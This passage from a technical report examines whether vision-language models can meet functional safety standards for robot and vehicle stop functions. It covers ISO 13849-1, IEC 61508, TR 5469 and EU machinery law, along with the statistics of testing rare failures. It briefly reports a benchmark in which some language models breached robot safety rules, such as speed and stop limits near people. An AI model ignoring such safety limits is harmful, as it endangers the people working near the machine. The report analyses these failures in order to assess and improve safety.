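The machinery standards set figures for the acceptable rate of failure, whereas ISO 21448 leaves it to the carmaker. A function that stops a robot before it hits someone typically must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure applies to equipment that breaks. The standards put separate requirements on the sensor to address cases where working equipment misses a person or misjudges where they are, and a VLM has most trouble meeting these.

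### How a stop function gets its rating

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, rates each safety function with a performance level (PL) from a to e. The maker determines the required level from three properties of the hazard: whether the injury could be serious and permanent (S2) or slight (S1), whether people face the hazard often (F2) or seldom (F1), and whether they have a chance of avoiding it (P1) or hardly any (P2). The loaded warehouse robot can crush a foot and encounters people a hundred times a day, so its hazard is rated S2 and F2. If workers can usually step aside, the safety function needs PL d. If the aisle is too narrow for that, the function needs PL e.

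| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Rough equivalent in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

The maker then has to show that the finished function reaches the level. For a single chain of parts, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is roughly

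λ ≈ (1 − DC) / MTTF_D

where MTTF_D is the mean time to a dangerous failure and DC is the diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect. A chain with an MTTF_D of 100 years, or 876,000 hours, and no self-tests fails dangerously about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which just misses PL d. Self-tests that catch 90% of the failures bring the rate down to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

ISO 13849-1 also sorts control systems into categories by structure. Category B is a basic single channel, Category 1 adds well-tried components, and Category 2 adds regular self-tests. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which normally means two channels. In Category 4, the function must also survive undetected faults that build up over time. Two computers running the same VLM could satisfy the structural part of Category 3, but if the model estimates 2.6 m for a person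 at 1.8 m, both would report the same wrong distance.

The equivalents in the table come from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics across industries, which uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. It defines failure more broadly than ISO 26262 does. A unit that does not operate as required has failed, even if nothing in it is broken. If the specification limits overestimates to 0.5 m, an estimate that is 0.8 m too long can count as a failure.

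If a vision-language model places kneeling workers too far away, the error would be a systematic failure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or documentation can remove. The model's error fits this definition well, since its cause lies in the model's weights and it will recur until someone changes the model or the system around it. The robot's maker therefore can't argue, as a carmaker can under ISO 26262, that the error is outside the standard's scope.

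IEC 61508 prescribes methods such as reviews and structured testing for avoiding systematic failures, but it gives no failure rate for these failures. The methods assume that engineers wrote the function from a specification. In one of its few direct mentions of AI, the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

If each of the fifty warehouse robots runs for 2,000 hours a year, their stop functions would have one dangerous hardware failure in ten years across the whole fleet at the upper limit of PL d. The robot's illustrative requirement, which allows one excessive overestimate in 100,000 close encounters, would permit about twelve a year across the fleet. A PL d certificate for the hardware would therefore cover less than a hundredth of the failures. To make overestimates as rare as hardware failures, the maker would have to tighten the limit to about one in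 12.5 million encounters.

### What counts as detecting a person

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, uses these ratings. Its 2011 edition set PL d with Category 3 as the default for safety functions, and the 2025 edition sets out the functional safety requirements more explicitly. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot at a calculated distance from people. Its safety function includes everything from the sensor to the brakes, so a VLM that supplies the distance is part of it.

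It is easy to overlook the sensor when writing safety rules for robots. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave language models five safety rules for controlling a humanoid robot, based on protective measures in ISO 10218-2:2025. The robot may move at no more than 30% of its top speed when a person is within 1 m, and it must stop when a person is within 0.5 m or its camera disconnects. The researchers acknowledge that the depth camera isn't safety-rated, but argue that no rule depends on its accuracy because the robot stops if the camera is lost.

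That argument covers a camera that fails completely but not one that measures wrongly. If a person is 0.4 m away and the camera reports 1.2 m, the camera is still connected and neither distance rule takes effect. The stop rule also leaves little time. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.5 m in 0.31 s, but the benchmark gives a model 0.5 s to respond to a lost camera, to allow for the connection to a data centre.

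In the main trials, software supplied the distances as text, so the trials tested whether models follow a rule, not whether they can judge distance from images. Across 40 sessions of 100 commands each, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had few or no full violations, but GPT-4o-mini had up to 13 in one session. Replacing older conversation with a summary reduced the cloud models' behavioural problems by 42 to 57%, but raised GPT-4o-mini's violations from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. These are small, older models, and stronger ones would probably do better. Still, an ordinary program can check a distance against a limit every time. Bajrami and colleagues recommend leaving such limits to conventional monitors and using language models for judgements that are hard to program, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first.

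The warehouse robot would more likely come under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. It requires PL d for detecting people in the vehicle's path and specifies two test objects. One is an upright cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm high, about the size of a lower leg. The other is 200 mm across and 600 mm long, and lies on the floor like a fallen person.

These cylinders work for a laser scanner, which responds to anything that reflects its light. A VLM prompted for the distance to the nearest person could correctly identify the cylinder as a grey tube, not a person, and fail the test. Changing the prompt to "nearest object" might let it pass, but the result would reveal little about how the model handles a worker kneeling behind a pallet. The maker would need to add tests with realistic human figures in many postures, clothes and degrees of concealment, which the standard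 doesn't specify.

Safety laser scanners also have a product standard, IEC 61496-3, which requires them to detect material that reflects as little as 1.8% of their light, about as dark as black corduroy. Engineers chose this test because they know that scanners miss objects that return too little light. Nobody has identified an equivalent test case for VLMs, and there may be hundreds, some involving the wording of the prompt. Other parts of the series cover camera-based protective devices that compare a scene with a known pattern or use stereo vision, but neither category includes a model that infers distance from a single image.

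### Homes and humanoids

Makers have to prove different things for different types of robot. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, which may share a room with children and frail people who have had no training. A safety argument based on standing adults in lit aisles doesn't cover a toddler crawling across a rug. The maker would have to measure the model's errors again, even if the robot's hardware and the model were the same as in the warehouse.

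Cutting power to the motors makes most machines safer, but a humanoid robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person whose presence triggered the stop. To stop safely, it needs power and working balance control as well as a correct distance estimate and a prompt stop command. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

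### A sensor that reports its own confidence

IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, is probably the best fit for an unusual sensor. It covers safety-related sensors that protect people, including types that existing product standards don't fully address. The sensor's output may be a decision, such as "person present", or a measurement, such as "2.6 m". The specification also allows the output to include confidence information, so that a controller can treat uncertain measurements differently from reliable ones. The warehouse robot does this when it calculates its speed from a lower bound on distance.

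A VLM's plain distance estimate includes no confidence information, but a program could add a lower bound on the distance and the bound's coverage, giving the controller the kind of information it needs. The bound would then be part of the safety function and would need evidence as strong as that required for the rest of the function.

Conformal prediction can supply only part of that evidence because its guarantee holds only on average, while a protective sensor must detect people reliably throughout its declared range of lighting, dust and temperature. Conformal prediction also provides no confidence information about a person the model fails to mention.

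A general-purpose VLM is unlikely to meet the specification for a stop function by itself, because there is too little evidence about its rare errors, not because of the format of its answers. It might still serve as one part of a sensor system whose other parts can detect what it misses.

### Where AI may sit in a safety function

TR 5469 is the most direct treatment of AI in the general functional safety literature. It says that mature functional safety standards don't currently cover the use of AI, and that some forbid it. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements that a maker could certify a product against. It classifies an application along two axes. The first is the usage level, shown here with possible examples from the warehouse.

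| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | The VLM's distance triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions | A VLM checks whether dirt covers the scanner's window |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development; in B1 the finished function can decide automatically, in B2 it can't | A language model helps to write the braking program |
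| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The VLM steers around people, and a scanner stops the robot if that fails |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A VLM on a separate computer reads bin labels |

Many makers will aim for Level C, which TR 5469 illustrates with an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the VLM steers well enough that each robot's scanner has to stop it only 10 times a working day, and the scanner fails one time in a million. The fleet of fifty can then expect 0.125 failures over a 250-day year. If an update makes the VLM steer worse and each scanner has to act 100 times a day, the expected number rises to 1.25, even though the scanners haven't changed. A maker that puts the VLM at Level C therefore still has to monitor how often the robots rely on the scanner.

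The second axis is the class of the AI technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. They can't fully do so for Class II technology, but they can identify other methods that give it the necessary properties. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III technology.

A VLM that estimates distance doesn't fit Class I, for the same reasons it fits badly into the software requirements of ISO 26262. A fixed model with open weights, tested on one camera in a narrow ODD, might be a candidate for Class II. A general-purpose model that runs on its supplier's servers, with undisclosed training data, looks more like Class III when used at Level A1. The same model could be acceptable at Level C or D, so the class depends on both the model and its use.

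TR 5469 also places these measures in an order of priority taken from IEC 61508. A maker should first make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. Lowering the robot's top speed belongs to the first step. A stop function belongs to the second, which is the only step where TR 5469 covers AI. For the warehouse robot, a lower speed or a separate walkway may reduce the risk more cheaply than trying to prove that the VLM rarely overestimates distance.

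A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*) as a successor to TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, which a technical report can't. The series will cover the same three uses as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. It will also consider how security threats can affect safety. The committee draft of Part 3, which contains application examples, closed for comments on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change substantially, so makers can't yet design to it with confidence.

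### The case of Gemini Robotics ER 2

On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that plans a robot's tasks and uses other software to carry out the movements. Hansen and Xu report that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets the robot resume once the area is clear. Parada adds that the model can call safety tools and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and describes this as a key requirement in collaborative safety standards.

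Stopping for an approaching person is central to ISO 10218's rules for robots that share space with people. The standard requires the stopping function to have a demonstrated level of reliability, and a model can stop the robot when someone approaches without reaching that level.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical applications. The ban covers such applications in healthcare and transportation, and in other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Both a stop function that protects warehouse workers and the braking of the car in the other example fit that description. For the earlier 1.5 model, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* described stopping for people as part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

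A company can reasonably show a useful behaviour while refusing to guarantee it. A robot that usually stops by itself is better than one that never does, provided something else protects people. The danger is that a customer who sees the demonstration and reads the reference to safety standards might remove the laser scanner.

### What the scores mean for a stop

Google tested the model on two safety benchmarks. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the scores that Google published in a chart:

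| Model | Human Proximity (1 m) | Safety Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 95.9% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 51.1% | 47.2% |

ER 2 is a very large improvement over ER 1.6. If Human Proximity consists of yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, ER 1.6 scored barely above chance. It was Google's current robotics VLM until the day ER 2 came out, so the word "robotics" in a model's name doesn't show that the model is safe.

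The remaining 7% matters more for a rating, but a single percentage doesn't separate missed people from false alarms. If one error in ten were a missed person, the model would miss someone in 0.7% of cases, or 700 times as often as the warehouse robot's requirement allows. A robot with 100 close encounters a day would then miss someone on about half of its working days. Errors in a benchmark differ from errors in an aisle, and a robot gets several pictures of each person, although errors in successive pictures tend to be correlated.

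The "1 m" in the benchmark's name presumably refers to the distance at which a person counts as near. The warehouse robot needs 1.19 m of separation even with a reaction time of 0.1 s, and almost 2 m with 0.4 s. A model could therefore answer every question in such a benchmark correctly and still stop the robot too late to avoid hitting someone.

Speed is also a limitation, because the live-video version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second, according to Utomo. Someone who steps out just after one image could be 2.6 m closer to the moving robot by the next, which is the whole distance in the invented example. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 can identify the moment of an event in a video with an average error of 0.96 s. They say robots need latency below one second to operate safely, but the warehouse robot's limit at 2.6 m is 0.64 s.

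The model must notice when a person arrives and, before work resumes, judge correctly that the person has gone. It can fail at either step. A worker who crouches behind the robot's load is out of the camera's view but still in the danger zone. Liu and colleagues found models unreliable at locating objects that had dropped out of view. In a conventional design, a scanner or a worker pressing a reset button outside the zone would confirm that the area is clear.

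Even Google's privacy terms fit badly with a protective function. They require customers who collect personal data to keep identifiable people away from the robot until those people have been told about the data and have agreed to its use. A warehouse may be able to do this with its employees, but a protective stop matters most for a visitor who walks into the aisle unannounced and has not agreed to the data use.

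### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test more broadly whether models understand physical danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) present ASIMOV-2.0. They used AI models to turn descriptions of real injuries treated in US hospitals into 319 written scenarios and a set of short videos, and kept 287 of the videos. People supplied the correct answers. A third part has 164 generated images, each with a limit on the robot, such as the heaviest load it can lift. The model has to point to objects that respect the limit.

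The best models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely type of injury from text 92.3% of the time on average. On videos, accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 lower for Opus. In the image test, models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often the limit on what the robot's gripper could hold. Smaller, faster models, which robots are more likely to carry, generally scored lower than large ones. All the models improved when they had more time to reason, but a stop function must act too quickly to allow this.

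The timing results are the most relevant to a stop function. Jindal and colleagues asked people and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini's answer was off by 0.75 s on average and was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. A person walks about 1.2 m in 0.75 s. The human reference times are also approximate, because the team accepted a video if the standard deviation of the human answers was below one second.

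ASIMOV-2.0 can't show how well a model judges distance. An image generator produced the scenes, so there is no real distance between person and camera to check an estimate against. A model could recognise every danger in the benchmark and still estimate 2.6 m for a person standing 1.8 m away.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced with ER 2, tests a model in the role of supervisor. Parada describes tasks in which the model should refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a job is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is close to the "cannot determine" status that a distance report needs. Utomo notes that Google made the dataset public but put the scores in a separate safety technical report instead of the launch announcement. High scores would support using the model to plan work, where there is time to ask, but would add little to the case for using it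 in a stop function, which has to act before anyone can answer.

On 10 November 2026, Google released a newer vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as safer, more dexterous and more reliable. Results for ER 2 don't transfer to this model because it outputs movements rather than answers.

### What a rating would still need

To turn ER 2's behaviour into a rated safety function, a maker would first have to specify how close a person may come, how quickly the robot must stop, which conditions the function covers and what a safe stop means for that robot. The maker would then need to know how often the model misses or misplaces people under those conditions. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 representative encounters without a single excessive error. A benchmark with a few hundred or a few thousand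 questions is too small to establish a rate this low, though it can rule out a bad model.

Developers reach ER 2 through an online service, so the machine's maker doesn't know which processors run the model or how often they fail, and can't calculate the figures that ISO 13849-1 requires. The timers, counters and checksums that protect the car's data links can also make a lost connection safe here, but they can't detect a false "area clear" message that is correctly formed.

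The model would also have to stay the same. ISO 13849-1 normally assumes that a control system will be in use for 20 years. According to Utomo, ER 1.6 came out in April 2026 and Google shut it down less than five months later, on 31 August. ER 2 is available only as a preview. A supplier could withdraw such a model before an assessor has finished examining it. The evidence would then be of little use for assessing the replacement, because performance can change considerably between versions, as the benchmark scores of ER 1.6 and ER 2 show.

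Running an open-weight model on the robot's own computer avoids the problems of remote hardware and forced updates, but someone still has to show how rarely the model is wrong, which is much harder. Until then, the defensible use of ER 2 near people is at Level C, with a rated sensor that can stop the robot regardless of the model's output.

### What European law adds

Standards are mostly voluntary, but a robot sold in the European Union also has to meet machinery law. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It allows software to count as a safety component and sets a stricter rule for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer can't certify these components itself, even if it follows a harmonised standard, and must involve an independent conformity assessment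 body. The same rule applies to machinery with such a system built in, but only for that system.

It is debatable whether this covers a VLM with fixed weights. On a narrow reading, "self-evolving" means that behaviour changes during use, which excludes a frozen model. On a broad reading, it includes behaviour acquired through training instead of explicit programming, which would bring in every VLM. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "evolving". The broad reading fits the apparent purpose, because an outside assessor is useful whenever nobody can inspect a function's logic, and a frozen network is no easier to inspect than a learning one.

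A maker would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. A system that adjusts its safety margin from recent errors, as some of the conformal methods do, changes its own behaviour in operation. A system whose supplier replaces the model remotely arguably does too. Some of the regulation's requirements for such control systems would also be sensible for any VLM. The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and data on safety-related decisions must be recorded and kept for a year. After an accident with the warehouse robot, investigators could learn little from a log entry of "2.6 m" unless the maker had also stored the image, the prompt and the model version.

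As adopted, the EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in a product as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and product law must require an outside assessment. A VLM that triggers the robot's stop meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second also depends on how "self-evolving" is interpreted. A VLM that only chooses routes while a scanner protects people would usually meet neither.

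High-risk status creates duties covering risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These duties would fall mostly on the robot's maker. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider, so a maker that ignored Google's ban on safety-critical use would breach its contract and also take on these duties, including accounting for training data that only Google has seen.

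The 2024 text of the AI Act applies these duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law has also been under discussion. A maker planning a launch should therefore check the wording in force. The Machinery Regulation applies much sooner, and a robot whose stop function depends on a VLM will need a persuasive safety argument under it whatever happens to the AI Act.

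## What do present evaluations fail to show?

The warehouse robot's requirement allows its model to overestimate the gap to a person by more than 0.5 m in no more than 1 in 100,000 close encounters, within a time limit and under stated conditions. No published test shows that a VLM meets a requirement like this, and most tests contain too few independent cases to show it even if a model answered every question correctly. Many also leave out the direction of the error, the machine's movement, the model's response time or the conditions in which the result holds.

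### What a flawless run proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a flawless run leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Engineers call this the rule of three, and it gives the 60,000 encounters the car needs and the 300,000 the robot needs.

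| Independent trials, all without failure | Highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2% |
| 994 | 0.3% |
| 2,405 | 0.12% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

ActSpace-Bench, the indoor test by Liu and colleagues, has 994 questions. A model that answered them all correctly could still fail once in about 330 trials, 300 times as often as the robot's requirement allows.

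Higher confidence requires more testing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives the requirement as n ≥ −ln(α)/p, where n is the number of tests without a failure, p is the failure rate the system must stay below, and 1 − α is the confidence. The numerator, −ln(α), is about 3 at 95% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. When the formula is applied to fatal accidents per kilometre, with a target well below the rate for human drivers, the total cost exceeds a trillion euros even on the most favourable assumptions.

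A system can fail some trials and still be shown to meet its safety target if the test is large enough. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss no more than 1 sign in 500. With 100,000 representative images, the detector can miss up to 148 signs and still meet the target at 99.99% confidence. The robot's target is 200 times stricter, and a single failure would raise the number of encounters its test needs from 300,000 to about 474,000.

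The calculation also assumes that the maker finalized the system before testing it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing a classifier's settings after seeing the test results can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts on 1,000 trials each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each prompt has a 5% chance of completing its trials without a failure. If the prompts fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the engineer would keep that prompt.

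### Why a thousand images may count as a hundred

The n in these formulas is the number of independent trials, so correlated errors in successive images reduce it. A standard approximation for the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images from each encounter and ρ is the correlation between failures within an encounter. With 100 encounters of 30 images each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 194 independent ones. A flawless run would then show a failure rate below about 1.5%, and an engineer who counted images would report 0.1%.

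Published tests often draw many queries from few scenes. The 1,308 queries in ViewDiag concern only 176 pairs of objects in 80 scenes. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) examined this problem for lidar-based car detectors with KITTI and nuScenes, two widely used collections of driving recordings. They set limits on the share of wrong detections and calculated how much independent data it would take to show that a detector met them. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, neither collection was large enough for any of the limits.

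### What targeted tests and simulation can recover

Makers can test for a known danger by staging it instead of waiting for three million ordinary encounters. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a person kneeling behind a pallet, and the maker wants such cases to cause no more than one excessive overestimate per million encounters overall. The model can then fail in at most 1 in 1,000 of the kneeling cases, and 3,000 staged cases without a failure would support the claim that it meets this limit.

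The saving applies only to the kneeling cases. The other 999 encounters in every 1,000 still need their own evidence, and the calculation depends on knowing how often people kneel. If the true figure is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the risk is ten times as high. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that test inputs must be both representative of use and capable of revealing failures. Staged emergencies are good at revealing failures, but their raw failure rate isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use, and they can't include situations that nobody has thought of.

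Simulation supplies exact distances and lets testers repeat a collision thousands of times without hurting anyone, but the results depend on how the simulator models physics. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. In the usual setting, an agent that runs into a wall slides along it. When they switched sliding off, so that a blocked agent stayed where it was, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. OmniNav, the most successful agent, dropped from 67.5% to 31.4%. Only three of the papers they surveyed stated their sliding setting.

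The definition of a collision also affected the results. Some software infers contact from a failure to move, and when sliding was enabled, this method classified 78 to 88% of the runs with contact as contact-free.

Generated video can show even rarer events, but like the generated images in ASIMOV-2.0, it has no true distances to check an estimate against. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used generated video because real accidents are rare in robot recordings and unsafe to stage.

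### Errors in the dangerous direction

Most distance scores treat overestimates and underestimates alike. Cui and colleagues' benchmark separates the two directions of error, although it scores decisions rather than distances. Given one image and an instruction, a model chooses whether to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. A decision counts as complete if the type of response, the reason and the next action are all correct. The table gives results for three of the sixteen models on the 1,092 single-image tasks.

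| Model | Complete decisions | Proceeded when it should have refused, asked or taken precautions | Held back when it could have proceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 0.4% | 82.6% |

The small Qwen model scores 13 points higher than the larger one on the main score, but it chose to proceed in almost two-thirds of the cases that called for caution, while the larger model hardly ever did. The scoring contributes to its lead, because a correct "proceed" doesn't need an explanation of the risk. Someone who used the main score to choose a model for a machine near people would pick the more dangerous of the two. A distance benchmark could expose the same problem with almost no extra work by publishing the share of estimates that greatly exceeded the true distance.

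### Machines that keep moving

Questions about still images don't test whether a moving robot hits something on the way to its goal, and success rates in navigation tests don't either. Pham and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent stopped within 3 m of its destination, as is usual in this field. With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included contact with a wall or furniture. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with contact. The typical first contact came a third to almost halfway through the run, well before the agent was stopping at its destination. The simulator had no moving people and didn't measure force, so the figures don't directly measure injuries.

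*SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in simulated housework, where the danger came from how objects were placed, such as a liquid too close to something hot. Seven VLM-driven agents completed 52 to 73% of these tasks but only 16 to 40% safely. Checking only the final state of the room would have missed many of the unsafe steps.

Even fewer evaluations set time limits. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) points out that a model can raise its accuracy on questions about video by waiting until an event is over and the answer is obvious. Without a time limit, the warehouse robot's model could be marked correct for every person it identified, even if it reported each one only after the robot had hit them. Fast computation alone doesn't solve this, because a model can process each image quickly and still need many images to change its answer.

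*EgoSafetyBench* (2026) usefully tests whether a model can detect real danger without stopping for routine activity that only looks alarming. Its 1,200 scenarios are filmed from a robot's viewpoint and labeled every half second, which is too coarse to check the robot's 0.4 s reaction limit.

In the Corolla test by Ramabadran and colleagues, the model is under real time pressure because the car keeps moving while it works. Four models made eleven attempts, eight of which failed at the first turn. Each model's attempts took place in one continuous conversation, so they aren't independent. The test shows convincingly that three of the models couldn't drive the course under those conditions, but GPT-6 Astra's one successful run is almost no evidence of how often it would succeed.

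### Two tests closer to physical risk

*EgoProx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tests how well models understand the space around a person from video filmed at that person's eye level. Its 2,405 questions cover matters such as which way to walk to reach an object that has left the picture, or where a hand will go next. Most have five possible answers, so guessing scores 20% on those. On questions about approximate distances and angles for walking to a goal, people scored 60%, GPT-5 41% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%. On questions about the next interaction with an object, people scored 82%, GPT-5 46% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50%.

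Some evaluations present distances as intervals in a multiple-choice list. A model that picks the right interval gets full marks whether it would have said 2.1 m or 2.6 m, and a wrong choice doesn't show how far off its estimate was.

After training on 800 examples about gaze and head movements, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 39% to 65% on approximate distances and angles for object interactions, a type of question not included in the training. Li and colleagues conclude that the model already had spatial knowledge it couldn't use. It may also have learned the usual form of such questions and answers. Either way, a score that rises by 26 points after so little training is an unstable basis for a safety claim.

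TouchSafeBench, also from May 2026, tests whether a model can recognize a collision and warn of one in advance. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026, *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*) simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. They took 450 short clips from these episodes for each of two tasks. In the first, the model says whether the robot is safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it has to warn of a collision before it happens. Each clip consists of images from three moments.

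The main score is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. F1 combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The best model scores were 56% for the current state and 51% for early warning. One expert who saw the same kind of clips, with extra camera views, scored 74% and 75%. On average, the models recognised contact with a person in 39% of the relevant clips, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and contact with furniture or walls in 21%.

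Macro-F1 again combines two kinds of error with different consequences. With only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 gave a false warning in 77% of near misses. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did so in 34%, compared with 47% for the expert. But it was no better than the expert at predicting collisions, with an early-warning score of 42% against the expert's 60%. If the warehouse robot had 100 near misses a day, even a 34% false-warning rate would mean 34 needless stops.

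Even a perfect early-warning score wouldn't show that a model could protect the warehouse workers. Wang and colleagues took their clips of impending collisions with a person from 0.17 to 0.67 s before contact. The warehouse robot needs 0.4 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, so it would still be moving at impact in every clip. A perfect score on these 150 clips would also leave a true failure rate of up to 2% plausible.

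The most relevant result for distance estimates comes from a smaller test on recordings of real people walking around a real robot. GPT-5.5 had to judge whether the robot and a person were within 1 m of each other, and it was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its answers agreed with its own estimates of distance and movement in 49 of 50 clips, but those estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the motion-capture measurements, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. An ordinary program that compared the model's distance estimates with the 1 m limit would therefore have made much the same mistakes. The test was small and the camera was on a person's head, so the results may not carry over to a robot's own camera, but instruments measured the true distances, which is possible in few tests near people.

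### Conditions that the score leaves out

In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (September 2026), Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues propose a test that a carmaker could run before choosing a vision-language model. They gave three models 1,000 front-camera images from nuScenes and asked them to list the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in each one. Two people labelled the images by hand. The models didn't have to locate these objects or estimate their distance.

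| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists without any error | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Objects overlooked | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Objects invented | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |

All three models overlooked far more than they invented, and overlooking things is the more dangerous error in a car. The models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. The average response took six seconds, which is too long for braking.

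The images all show Boston in daylight and without bad weather, so even a perfect result wouldn't show how the models perform at night, in rain or in other cities. nuScenes has only 1,000 scenes, some from Singapore, so some of the 1,000 Boston images must share a scene and aren't independent. The instructions also told the models to ignore people on pavements, so reporting a child about to step off the kerb would count as an error, but missing the child would not.

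The differences between the three models were statistically significant, which helps an engineer choose among them but doesn't show that any of them is good enough. In a test of a runtime check, GPT-4o judged whether five answers from LLaVA agreed. The check accepted 62 answers, of which 57 were correct, but rejected 633 others that were scored as correct. A car that relied on this check would discard most of its usable information.

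Patel and Jung tested whether a result from one condition holds in another. They chose a threshold for discarding uncertain lidar detections in clear weather and applied it unchanged in rain, and did the same between near and far objects. When they treated every frame as independent, some thresholds that had kept wrong detections within the limit failed to do so in rain or at long range. In rain, a common measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections had not fallen, so a benchmark that reported only this measure would not have shown the problem. When they treated each recording, rather than each frame, as independent, they had too little data to prove either success or failure. They conclude that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence in another only after a test there.

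The warehouse robot's evaluation should give a separate result for each important part of its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to work in), such as dim aisles or kneeling workers, much as the Alpamayo R1 study reported each manoeuvre separately.

### Scores that reward guessing

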